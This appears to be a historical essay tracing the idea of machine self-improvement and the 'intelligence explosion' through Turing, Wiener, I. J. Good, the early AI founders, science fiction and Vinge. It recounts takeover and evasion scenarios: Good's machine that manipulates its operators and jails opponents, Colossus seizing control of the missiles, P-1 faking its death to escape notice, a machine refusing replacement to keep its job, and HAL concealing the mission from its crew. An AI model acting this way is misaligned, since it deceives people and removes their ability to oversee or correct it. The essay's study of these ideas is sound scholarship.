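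In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed that researchers build a machine with the mind of a child and then teach it. He also wrote that a computer could help to write its own programmes and improve them by observing the results of its behaviour. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

A year later he told an audience in Manchester that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He said the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way that Samuel Butler mentions in *Erewhon*. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing's remark on BBC radio in May 1951 that even if we could keep such machines subservient, "for instance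 by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

Turing's reading of Butler is well documented. He named *Erewhon* in Manchester and also listed it in the bibliography of the 1950 article, where he specified the three chapters that make up "The Book of the Machines" but dated the novel seven years too early. It is less clear what he took from it. Butler's machines gain power over many generations because people keep the useful ones and improve them, whereas Turing's gain it much faster, within their own working lives, through experience and conversation. Turing cites Butler for the outcome, machines taking control, but does not mention Butler's account of how it happens.

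Turing's Manchester argument also lacks the step that Good would add, because it does not claim that each improvement makes the next one easier. A machine that learns quickly may overtake its teachers and then slow down. Turing had earlier suggested that a machine might rewrite its own programmes, which comes nearer to recursive self-improvement.

### Wiener's fables and Samuel's reply

Wiener worried more about what people would ask machines to do than about how clever the machines would become. By 1950 he was arguing in public that computers resemble brains. Kobler contrasted Wiener's view that computers remember, choose and correct their own mistakes with that of Howard Aiken of Harvard, who said that they "can't think any more than a stone".

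In May 1960 *Science* published Wiener's article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. His main example was a checkers program that had learned to beat its creator, the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel. Wiener concluded that a machine can surpass its designer's abilities, and that this makes it dangerous as well as useful. It may act so fast that people find out what it is doing too late to intervene. He argued that its makers must therefore be sure in advance that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.

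Wiener argued this last point through fables. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water, doesn't know the spell to stop it, and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a couple wish for 200 pounds. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the machinery has killed their son, and hands them 200 pounds in compensation. Wiener's modern example was a computer trained on war games. If its rules for victory left out something the country cared about, it might win on points while sacrificing the country.

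Wiener's *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) retells these tales and adds the Golem of Prague, the clay servant of Jewish legend. It also discusses machines that reproduce, and describes a device that learns to imitate another by receiving the same random electrical signals and adjusting itself until its output matches. The device copies the other machine's behaviour but does not improve on it.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960, in an article subtitled *A Refutation*. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel saw a complete gap between a machine carrying out human wishes, however elaborately, and developing wishes of its own.

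This reply carried authority because Wiener had used Samuel's own program as evidence, but it misses most of Wiener's argument. The couple in Jacobs's story get what they wished for, and the harm comes from what they failed to mention. A machine could do the same kind of harm while following its programmer's instructions exactly, and the trouble would probably start with what Samuel called "secondary" intentions. Samuel had a better case against the fables themselves. The paw seems to choose the cruellest way to supply the money, whereas a computer has no preference for cruelty. Someone who pictures a genie will expect malice, but the more realistic danger is a machine that doesn't take the son's life into account.

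Wiener therefore drew on fiction more openly than the other three, but he used old tales to explain a danger and did not claim to have learned of it from them. He could have used science fiction to make the same point. In *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computer stories for a trade magazine, Ascher (1962) gave "literal fulfilment" its own heading. One of her examples is a railway that falls into confusion because someone left a small detail out of the scheduling program. Wiener had even published two science fiction stories of his own in 1952, under the name W. Norbert. In his warnings, though, he preferred Goethe and Jacobs, whom more of his readers would have known.

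### Good's "explosion", 1951–1962

Good was a Cambridge mathematician and a strong chess player who worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Good (1951) first raised the subject of superhuman machines near the end of a review of a book by Douglas Hartree, who had helped to build a differential analyser, the kind of calculator that Bush's group had developed at MIT. Hartree had an open mind on the "exciting" question of whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good answered that if future computers could do so, existing ones presumably could too, with a suitable programme and a supply of random numbers. He wrote that a superhuman machine "could become a modern oracle", and that a machine would probably go from being our inferior to being our superior once it could do its own programming. He then dropped the subject because such speculation did not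 suit Hartree's matter-of-fact style.

The loop appears eight years later, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture Good gave on 2 June 1959 at IBM's research centre in New York State while working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service. A perceptron is an early network of artificial neurons that learns to recognise patterns. Good said that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design an even better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody would need to work. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would, he said, depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

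Good described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, he reasoned, but spent only about a million of them on human forms. A machine with a baby's potential would therefore cost many times as much as the lizard machine, but would pose no fundamentally new obstacle. A "small percentage increase in cost" would then buy the potential of the baby Newton. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine and other sciences would "make giant strides every month". Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

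Good also considered how the plan might fail. Machines might have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, and so search stores of information very well but write uninspired poetry. Or a brain with too many neurons, living or artificial, might become impossible to organise, like an overgrown business. Good thought it more likely that the human body sets the limit, because a larger head would make us top-heavy. Machines would not have that problem, and this was his best reason for expecting that they could exceed human intelligence. An editor of the volume was more doubtful and added a note that some problems might resist even a very good machine. The editor argued that humans get clues from experiences that no one can translate into machine language, which is much the same advantage that Campbell gave Roal over F-1.

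Good wrote that if the ceiling did exist, the main hope for explosive progress would be "specially bred men and women", and that the ceiling might last only until these geniuses attacked the problem. He cited a 1961 article by R. A. McConnell in a bulletin for biologists as his source, so the resemblance to Campbell's "Rebellion", in which selective breeding rescues humanity, is not good evidence that he borrowed the idea from Campbell.

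Good's use of "explosion" changed between these texts. In 1959 he associated it with the handover of science and technology to machines. In a note to the 1962 essay, he defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred in any science, so he was describing an explosion of scientific knowledge. He did not write of an explosion of intelligence until 1965. Von Neumann had used the word "explosive" first, in his Illinois lectures, but these were not published until 1966, so Good cannot have found it there in print. A process in which each step sets off more of the same would easily have suggested the word to people who remembered the atomic bombs of 1945.

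### The argument of 1965

The famous version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. According to the footnote that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, it grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and Good completed the final version in May 1964. Most of its fifty or so pages are about how networks of neurons might store meaning. Good devoted only about four pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and put the argument itself in a few sentences. Set out in steps, it runs:

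1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, and its greater ability keeps yielding better designs.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would be left far behind.

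Good doesn't state the fourth step, but he needs it, because his definition alone supports only the start of the process. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a much better designer than they are, it can presumably improve on their work at least once. Good doesn't say in his definition how difficult the next improvement will be.

Suppose the first improved design takes a year. Each new machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, but each further improvement takes four times as much work as the last. The second design then takes two years, the third takes four, and the eighth takes 128. Progress almost stops, even though all these machines fit Good's definition. An explosion requires the designers' ability to grow at least as fast as the difficulty of the problem. Whether it would is an engineering question, so a definition can't settle it.

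Good offered little support for this. He wrote in 1959 that the explosion would "clearly" occur, and in 1962 and 1965 that it would "unquestionably" do so. His comparison between an ordinary baby and Newton suggests that a small difference in brains can make a large difference in ability, but it isn't evidence about abilities beyond Newton's. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes the early arguments in this field, including Good's, as purely speculative, because the people making them had neither a formal framework nor the observations to support such large claims. It also dates the idea to Good's 1965 paper, six years too late.

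Good continued that people would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. The condition is awkward because a machine that was not docile could give advice that suited itself, and its owners would have to be able to distinguish this from the sound advice a docile machine might give.

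By 1970, Good had seen the difficulty with simply switching the machine off. In a passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he imagines the machine recommending its own operators, who are well paid and too old to worry about losing their jobs. It later replaces them with robots and has its opponents ridiculed, and finally imprisoned or executed. The machine doesn't need force at first, because people have come to follow its recommendations. Good concluded that we must monitor the machine's motivation, and he called for an association to study the subject.

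In the same paper, Good considered a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced people and formed a complex and interesting society. He gave it a value of zero, which he ranked above societies in which most people live in misery. In 1879, George Eliot's narrator had also imagined unconscious successors to humanity, and thought they would at least make less fuss than people do.

### The machine that would not design a better one

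Immediately after his warning about control, Good called it curious that people so seldom make "this point" outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The remark appeared in a technical series on computing, and it is the closest any of the four came to acknowledging the genre. It is unclear whether "this point" means the whole argument about better and better machines or only the danger of losing control.

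If Good meant the danger, science fiction often described it, but so did the press. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that the computer was making real the fears behind the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the magazines. If Good meant the loop, in which machines design better machines, he may have overestimated how often it appeared in fiction. Ascher sorted her stories under headings such as creativity, elections and chess, and none of the headings concerns the loop. Her closest example is "The Maker of Computing Machines", in which a godlike inventor builds a series of ever more capable computers and realises too late that he should have given them the goal of benevolence, but the inventor does all the designing. Ascher left out robot stories, so she would have missed some candidates, but the theme cannot have been very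 prominent in 1962.

Good attached three references to his sentence about the intelligence explosion. They are most probably his own texts of 1951, 1959 and 1962, because the 1962 essay cites the other two when it makes the same claim. If so, he was tracing the idea through his own work and gave no reference for his remark about science fiction.

Good described one story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. He had raised the same difficulty in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, but he mentioned no story then. He may already have had it in mind, or he may have read it later and recognised his own problem. Both times, he suggested letting the machine improve itself, for example by adding equipment, so that it would never have to be replaced by a rival. But he expected the machine to change beyond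 recognition, and a selfish machine might regard that as a slower kind of replacement.

Good gave neither author nor title, and the story remains unidentified. Campbell's "The Metal Horde" does not fit. Its rival brains could each design a superior and choose not to, but nobody asks them to, and they fear having to obey the new brain, not unemployment. None of the stories that Ascher summarises fits either. The nearest is "The Pacifist", in which a computer solves problems in pure mathematics but answers military ones with insults. The machine's concern for its job in Good's story suggests a humorous story of the 1940s or 1950s, though that is only a guess.

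Whichever story it was, Good took from it a reason why the self-improvement loop might never start, rather than the idea of an intelligence explosion. Going by his own account, this is his most specific debt to fiction.

### Where Good's idea came from

Turing is a stronger candidate than any story as an influence on Good, and the evidence spans about twenty years. Barrat writes that at Bletchley Park the two men played chess and Go together and talked about computers, intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. They stayed in contact after the war. In his 1951 review, Good credited "Turing and others" with addressing how to programme a machine to think, and his 1962 essay begins with Turing's article in *Mind*.

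However, the acknowledgement covers the general subject, not the loop in which a machine designs a better machine, which then does the same. Good's threshold of 1951, a machine that does its own programming, is close to what Turing had published the year before, but the loop does not appear in the texts by Turing discussed here. Turing may have suggested it in conversation, or Good may have reached it by himself once he had accepted that machines would think, since the only further step in his argument is that design is a kind of thinking.

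Good gave another explanation in a 1996 interview with the statistician David Banks, which Barrat reports. He said his study of artificial neural networks had moved him to write the 1965 paper. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together, and Frank Rosenblatt had built the perceptron on similar principles. Good thought such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to produce an intelligent machine. Barrat dates Good's work on the perceptron for IBM to 1960 and says the intelligence explosion was "born" in the talks two years later. Those dates are too late, because Good's 1959 lecture already included both "perceptrons" and the explosion. The lecture is consistent with the rest of the story, since it shows that Good was already thinking about neural networks when he first described the loop, but an interview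 37 years later is weak evidence about which thought came first.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction". Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, also told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

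There is no known evidence that von Neumann, Turing, Wiener or Good had read Campbell's stories of the 1930s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* mentions "The Last Evolution" only as a parallel to Butler and doesn't connect it to any of the four. Their not mentioning the stories is weak evidence that they hadn't read them, and the story Good mentions without naming shows that he knew at least some science fiction. Only Wiener has a documented link to Campbell, and Campbell's letter to him was about dianetics.

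## Fictional computers that grow, and the first AI laboratories, 1953–1981

When Campbell wrote "The Last Evolution" in 1932, nobody had built an electronic computer. By the early 1950s companies were selling them, and writers became more specific about how a machine might improve. They imagined automatic factories, growing stores of data, and programs that spread from one computer to another. In 1955 a few researchers named their field artificial intelligence and listed self-improvement among the problems to study, though they wrote much less than novelists did about its possible consequences.

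### Weapons that change during a war

In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), the American side has almost lost a war with the Soviet Union when it introduces the claws, small metal spheres with spinning blades that hunt anything warm. The first claws are slow, and Soviet troops destroy them nearly as fast as they appear. Engineers on the Moon improve the designs, and automatic factories deep under Soviet-held ground build them. People leave the factories alone because they are too dangerous to approach. Within a year of the first claws, the factories are producing designs of their own.

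The new models look human. One is a wounded soldier who begs to be let into a bunker, and another is a small boy with a teddy bear who follows an officer home. Once one gets inside, it lets in the rest. American troops wear a tab whose radiation disables the original claws, but once the factories take over the designing from people, they line the new models with lead and the tab stops working. In "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin simply trusts that the First Law has survived ten redesigns, but the failure of the tab in Dick's story is a good reason to doubt that kind of assumption.

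*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* groups the story with "Automata" and "The Last Evolution" because its machines learn to design their offspring. But Dick shows only the finished models. The factories may keep whatever gets past the guards, a kind of selection, or they may reason out each change in advance. A soldier called Klaus says that each kind was better than the last, though he turns out to be a claw himself. The models get better at deceiving and killing people, but nothing suggests that the factories get better at designing them, so the story has self-designing machines without a clear self-improvement loop.

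Dick was more interested in the disguises. In a comment reproduced on Philip K. Dick Fans, he said the question behind the story was the most important he knew: how to tell a human being from something that only looks like one. At the end, Major Hendricks gives the last rocket to a woman called Tasso, then sees a line of identical Tassos walking towards him. He realises that her model built its bomb to destroy the other models, so the claws, which humans can no longer stop, may stop one another.

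Anatoly Dneprov, the author of "Crabs on the Island", was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press's *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018). In his story, mechanical crabs improve only through selection. The engineer Cookling and the narrator, Bud, spend three days distributing iron, copper and zinc around an island two miles wide, then unpack one crab, which weighs less than ten pounds and runs on sunlight.

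Schlock Value's *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021) retells how the crab builds others from the metal, each slightly different. When the metal runs out, the crabs begin to take one another apart. Cookling is delighted, because they will improve without him spending hours in a laboratory. He wants to release them among an enemy's tanks and guns. When Bud asks how to keep the crabs away from their own side's tanks, Cookling says they can work that out later.

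For one day the most successful crabs are small, quick ones that are lighter because they have no batteries. At sunset they stop, and larger crabs eat them. An engineer would have foreseen this problem, but selection eliminates a bad design only after it fails.

The amount of metal on the island also limits the crabs. Once they have used up the ingots, a bigger crab can be made only from the metal of several smaller ones. The contest also rewards crabs for beating other crabs, which is a different skill from destroying tanks. One of the last crabs Bud sees is gigantic, with a mouth almost half the size of its body. It might be a poor weapon, even though it came from exactly the process Cookling wanted.

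Taylor and Dorin find "echoes" of Dick in Dneprov, but they don't mention that Dick also compares one of his machines to a crab. Hendricks watches a claw disappear into the ash "like some hideous metal crab". But a crab is an obvious model for a small armoured machine with claws, and there is no evidence that Dneprov had read Dick's story, which appeared in an American magazine in 1953. English-speaking researchers could have read Dneprov's story from 1968 onward, after the Moscow publisher Mir included it that year in the anthology described in Mir Titles' *The Molecular Cafe* (2019).

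### A million years for each design

In Fredric Brown's very short story "Answer" (1954), which Hipple (2020) quotes in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, engineers connect the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that now there is. The machine gains its new ability the instant someone throws the switch, entirely from the connection and without any design.

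Asimov's "The Last Question" also ends with a computer in God's place, but Asimov describes how it got there. In 2061 Multivac, a computer miles long, already adjusts and corrects itself, because no human could do this quickly enough. Two technicians ask it whether people can ever reverse entropy, the gradual loss of usable energy that will eventually put out the stars, and it answers that it has insufficient data. People ask later computers the same question over an immense period and get the same answer.

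By the time a computer called the Universal AC serves every galaxy, humans have long had no part in making it. Each Universal AC designs and builds a more capable successor, which absorbs the old machine's data and personality. This is recursive self-improvement without human involvement, whereas in Asimov's earlier story "The Evitable Conflict", mathematicians still ran each step.

The series is not an intelligence explosion, because each machine spends a million years or more gathering the data it needs for the next design. A cleverer machine could think faster but would still have to wait for the data, as the builders in the first section's example had to wait a month for their hardware. The series ends when there is no more data to collect. The final computer, alone after the death of the universe, works out how to reverse entropy and does so.

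Campbell's "Night" has a similar setting, but its machines look forward to the end, whereas Asimov gives his machine a use for complete knowledge. The visible part of the Universal AC is a shining globe two feet across, and Campbell's pilot is a four-foot globe. Asimov could easily have known the earlier story, but the resemblance doesn't establish that he drew on it. His story first appeared in *Science Fiction Quarterly* in November 1956, according to Fandom's *The Last Question*. Good, who read some science fiction, described the loop at IBM less than three years later, but no evidence connects his description to the story.

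### Missiles and networks

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer. According to the review blog Science Fiction Though the Decades, the project's manager puts the machine into service early, against his own advice, because the president is in a hurry. Colossus then contacts a similar Soviet machine. The two exchange mathematics that soon goes beyond their makers' knowledge, and they use the missiles to make both governments obey. The designers protected Colossus so well against attack that they cannot switch it off, the same mistake Sledge makes in "With Folded Hands". By the end, Colossus is planning a larger machine for people to build.

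Self-improvement matters less in the novel than *AI Risk & Opportunity* suggests when it lists the book as a picture of an arms race in which one computer "self-improves enough to take control". Colossus has the missiles from the start, and a much less intelligent machine could use them to blackmail the world. Unlike the older stories, the novel gives a reason why people might hurry to build a machine they don't trust.

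The same timeline quotes an argument that a writer named Cade made in 1966, without a plot. Cade argued that a nation that builds a superhuman machine will want its advice on policy. If the nation restricts what the machine may know, the advice will be poor, and if it doesn't, the machine is effectively in charge. Nations that refuse this arrangement will be dominated by nations that accept it, until a single authority rules the Earth. The argument rests on the doubtful assumption that the best-advised country always wins. It requires a very capable machine, but not one that redesigns itself.

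The title *Colossus* is weak evidence that Jones knew of the real Colossus, a codebreaking computer Good had worked with at Bletchley Park. The British government kept the machine secret until the 1970s. Jones might have heard of it through his service in the Royal Navy, but no document shows that he did, and "colossus" is an ordinary word for something enormous.

Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is about a program rather than a giant computer. P-1 begins as a student's attempt to break into other people's computers. At first it learns only how to enter new systems and copy itself into them. Later, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, it has original ideas about how to increase its own intelligence. It also starts to protect itself and acquire more computers, since both help with almost any other goal it might have. It learns to fake its own death so that people stop looking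 for it while it grows.

P-1 therefore improves both by spreading and by changing its own methods, and changing its methods is closer to Yampolskiy's test than anything in *Colossus*. It is limited by the number of computers it can reach and the risk that someone will notice. It does not need to build a successor, so it avoids the difficulty in Good's unnamed story about a machine that feared for its job.

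Ryan had precedents in both real programs and earlier fiction. In 1971 Bob Thomas, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) described a "tapeworm" program loose on a network.

Brunner's idea also influenced research. John Shoch and Jon Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto with programs that copied themselves onto idle machines to share a large computation. They credited Brunner for the name "worm". One night a worm malfunctioned and disabled machines throughout the building. The acknowledged borrowing covers self-copying, not self-improvement, and Shoch and Hupp described Brunner's all-powerful version as far beyond what anyone could then build.

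### A machine that loses interest

Stanisław Lem, a Polish novelist who had read Wiener and Shannon after the war, published the first part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the full version in 1981. In the book, the American military builds a series of increasingly powerful computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth, Golem XIV, announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrines, even when its owners threaten to take it apart. The Pentagon has spent 276 billion dollars on computers that turn out to be philosophers.

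Golem, which isn't hostile, lectures to scientists at MIT about how poorly evolution designed them, and in a later lecture it describes what lies above its own level. In Lem's scheme, intelligence comes in levels with gaps between them, and a mind on one level cannot work out what the next is like. To go higher, it has to rebuild itself without knowing the result, and it may destroy itself or end up in a form from which it cannot go further. Another machine, Honest Annie, is already beyond conversation with people. Eventually Golem falls silent too, and the humans can't tell whether it has moved up a level or broken down.

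Good had considered that machines might have a ceiling, but he treated this as a question of how much hardware a brain can organise. Lem's gaps raise a different objection to the fourth step of Good's argument, in which each better machine is also a better designer. Suppose each redesign adds a little ability until the mind reaches a gap, and each attempt to cross it has a one in ten chance of success. If a thousand minds tried, a hundred might succeed, but a single mind that values its own survival has good reason not to try. Lem offers no evidence that intelligence has such gaps, and in 1981 there was no evidence against them either.

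Campbell's F-2 could not understand the white sphere, which was another machine. Golem has the same difficulty with its own future self, so letting a machine improve itself, as Good suggested, would not remove the difficulty.

### What the founding papers said

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to hold a meeting at Dartmouth College the following summer. Their request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the field its name. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and "improve themselves".

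Self-improvement is also the fifth of their seven research topics, but they gave it only three sentences. They thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes for this deserved more study, and that the question could also be studied in the abstract. Self-improvement in this sense includes a machine learning to play better checkers. They didn't discuss how fast a machine might improve or what would happen if it kept going. Shannon was by his own account an avid reader of science fiction, but the ideas in these three sentences needn't have come from it.

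McCarthy came much closer to the loop of self-improvement in *Programs with Common Sense*, which he presented at a conference in Teddington, near London, in 1958. He proposed a program that would draw conclusions from facts stated in a logical language, so that people could change its behaviour by telling it something new. One of his requirements for a machine to reach human intelligence was that almost all its behaviour should be improvable, and in particular that "the improving mechanism should be improvable".

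This condition matches Yampolskiy's later test for recursive self-improvement. McCarthy presented it as a design requirement and drew no forecast from it. Seven months later, Good made a weaker-sounding version of the idea central to a prediction about humanity's fate.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written a program that proved theorems in logic, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that the abilities of thinking machines would increase rapidly until, "in a visible future", machines could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This was a bold claim about the speed of research, but it didn't involve machines doing the research, and it stopped at the human level, where Good's argument begins.

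Minsky's survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) is mostly about how a program can search through possible solutions without trying them all. Minsky mentioned only in passing that intelligent machines might dominate the coming era. He was much more definite in *Scientific American* in September 1966. Once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". The machine would improve both itself and its model of itself, and after that the world would not be the same. He didn't know how near this threshold was.

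So at least one founder of AI, Minsky, expected something like runaway improvement, and he told a large general readership about it in his 1966 article. He named no story as his source, and Good's argument had by then been in print for several years. In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach published an even more dramatic version in *Life* magazine. He quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person, that a few months later it would reach genius level, and that its powers would soon be incalculable. Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him. The 1966 article, which gives no dates, is safer evidence because Minsky wrote it himself.

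### What Minsky and McCarthy had read

Asimov's "Runaround" appeared in *Astounding* in March 1942, when Minsky was 14. In April 1992, just after Asimov's death, John Markoff quoted Minsky in the *New York Times* as saying that after the story appeared he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". Minsky recalled wondering how a robot could have common sense, intuition and emotions, and how brains manage these things.

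Minsky, a founder of AI, was crediting a story that Campbell had bought and edited. He did so fifty years after reading it, in a tribute to its author, so he may have been generous. But he named the story, the magazine and the month, and the questions he recalled resemble his later research. The story interested him in building minds. It could not have taught him about recursive self-improvement, because its robot, Speedy, doesn't become any cleverer. Minsky stayed interested in science fiction and later wrote an afterword to Vernor Vinge's *True Names*.

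McCarthy gave a different account of how he started. In a 1989 interview with the historian William Aspray, he traced his interest in machine intelligence to a symposium on the brain at the California Institute of Technology in September 1948, when he was 21. Von Neumann gave his lecture on automata there, so McCarthy could have heard the idea of machines that build better machines directly from a mathematician. But he remembered the meeting for its comparisons between computers and brains, not for that idea.

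The childhood book that McCarthy recalled for Dennis Shasha and Cathy Lazere's *Out of Their Minds* (1995) was *100,000 Whys*, a Soviet work of popular science. He wrote a science fiction story, "The Robot and the Baby", in 2001, so he can't have disliked the genre, but he didn't credit it with his choice of career.

Some of the younger people around the two men certainly read the pulps. Steve Russell, who programmed the first version of McCarthy's language Lisp, wrote the computer game *Spacewar!* at MIT in 1962 with several friends. One of them, J. M. Graetz, wrote in *The Origin of Spacewar* (1981) that they had been reading E. E. Smith's space adventures, in which heroes chase villains across the galaxy and invent new weapons on the way. Campbell had written the same kind of story in 1930. Graetz's account shows that such fiction reached people who built early AI systems and, in this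 case, inspired a game.

### Good and Minsky in *2001*

Hipple thinks the unease about intelligent machines in the fiction of these decades grew out of the technical discussion. For many stories his only evidence is the dates, but for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) contact with researchers is well documented. The director Stanley Kubrick, who developed the film with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, consulted both Minsky and Good while preparing it.

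Minsky described his part in an interview in David Stork's book *HAL's Legacy* (1997). He visited the set in England, where the ship's computer, HAL, was covered in colourful labels. When Kubrick asked his opinion, Minsky said that a real one would probably consist of plain black boxes, since people would not need to read labels on its parts. Kubrick had the set simplified. Minsky's advice was about how a computer would look and did not cover whether one could design a better computer.

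Clarke's novel of the same year drew more on the research. In his history of HAL, "Minsky and Good" show in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, so that engineers can grow an artificial brain much like a human one develops. Nobody can know the exact details of the brain they grow, which would be far too complicated to understand anyway. In reality, both men had worked on neural networks. Minsky built a learning machine from artificial neurons in 1951, and Good had lectured on perceptrons in 1959.

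I. J. Good, who coined the phrase "intelligence explosion", was one of the film's advisers, but Clarke mentions him in the novel for something else. HAL learns, but he doesn't redesign himself or build a successor. He breaks down because his orders require him both to report accurately to the crew and to hide the purpose of their mission. This is much closer to Wiener's warnings about badly chosen instructions than to Good's argument. Clarke also writes in the novel that breakthroughs in computing had occurred roughly every twenty years, in the 1940s, 1960s and 1980s, and that many people were worried because the next was due.

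## Vernor Vinge and the technological singularity, 1965–1993

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) sold a story to Campbell as a young man and later gave the technological singularity its name. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University for thirty years, and his novels won several Hugo Awards, science fiction's best-known prize. His first published story, "Apartness", appeared in 1965. Vinge is the most direct link between Campbell and the later literature because he wrote down what he had learned from dealing with Campbell about what an author can and cannot write. As far as his account shows, Campbell's own stories about machines that design better machines played no part in that lesson.

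### A chimpanzee with the government's files

Vinge recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) that in 1962, his last year of high school, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He calls this intelligence amplification, as opposed to artificial intelligence. He reasoned that memory is only information retrieval, which a machine can do, and saw no reason why hardware shouldn't help with reasoning too. In his plot, scientists would try the device on chimpanzees before trying it on the hero. His younger sister said the idea sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote the chimpanzee's story first and saved the "important" one, with a human hero, for later.

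Campbell published "Bookworm, Run!" in *Analog* in March 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a surgically altered chimpanzee whose brain has a wireless link to a computer. A mistake connects him to the United States government's central files, of which the Library of Congress makes up barely a tenth. Norman uses the files to escape from an underground research complex and identify the local Soviet spies.

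At first the files hinder Norman almost as much as they help him. When he passes a truck, its maintenance manual fills his mind. When he needs a password to open a door, he gets a mathematical report on passwords, and screams. By contrast, the first thinking machine in Campbell's "The Metal Horde" was good at picking out the relevant facts. Norman gets better at this with practice, but he never tries to improve the link or design a better one, so the story has no self-improvement loop.

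### Campbell's letter

Vinge told the rest in *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), a collection that reprinted the story. The reference page *Vinge law* quotes the passage. He says he never wrote the sequel about the first amplified human, but once "tried something similar". Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

This is Vinge's recollection, and because Campbell died in 1971, the book it appears in came out at least sixteen years after the letter. Vinge doesn't date the letter and quotes only its opening. He describes the rejected story only as "something similar," so it may have had nothing to do with Norman's world, though people who retell the anecdote often say that Campbell turned down the sequel itself.

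Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, as in Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as in Campbell's story "The Idealists". He added an option that Campbell "never mentioned", a superman who has gone senile, which implies that Campbell had suggested the others. Campbell had come close to following this advice in 1932, in "The Last Evolution". The golden sphere at the end of the story is supposed to be omniscient, but it speaks only a few sentences, and the narrator is F-2, the lesser machine that built it.

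Campbell was wrong if he meant every story about an amplified human, because Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon", the diary of a man whom surgery turns into a genius, had appeared in 1959. But Keyes's hero is no smarter than some real people have been, so an author can imitate him by reading what such people wrote. Campbell's remark is more plausible for minds much smarter than any real person's.

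In the same passage Vinge turned this into a claim about history. He had tried to extrapolate from existing technology, he wrote, and "found myself precipitated over an abyss". Writers face this problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own. When such intelligences really exist, extrapolation will break down and the world will "pass beyond our understanding". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

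1. A writer cannot portray the thoughts of a mind much greater than the writer's own.
2. To forecast a world that such minds run, a forecaster would have to know what they would think.
3. Forecasters are no cleverer than writers, so nobody can forecast that world.

Vinge took the first step of his argument from Campbell's letter. The words he quotes from Campbell don't mention forecasting, and the second, more important step is Vinge's own.

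### A name for the problem

In Vinge's "True Names" (1981), hackers meet in an imaginary landscape on a worldwide network and hide their real identities from the government. Their enemy, the Mailman, always takes a long time to answer. It turns out to be a program that an abandoned government project left on the network, where it has been growing ever since. It answers slowly because it is a mind running on too little computing power. To fight it, two of the hackers take over so much of the world's computing power that they briefly become superhuman. Vinge did eventually portray amplified humans, but mostly through what they could see and control.

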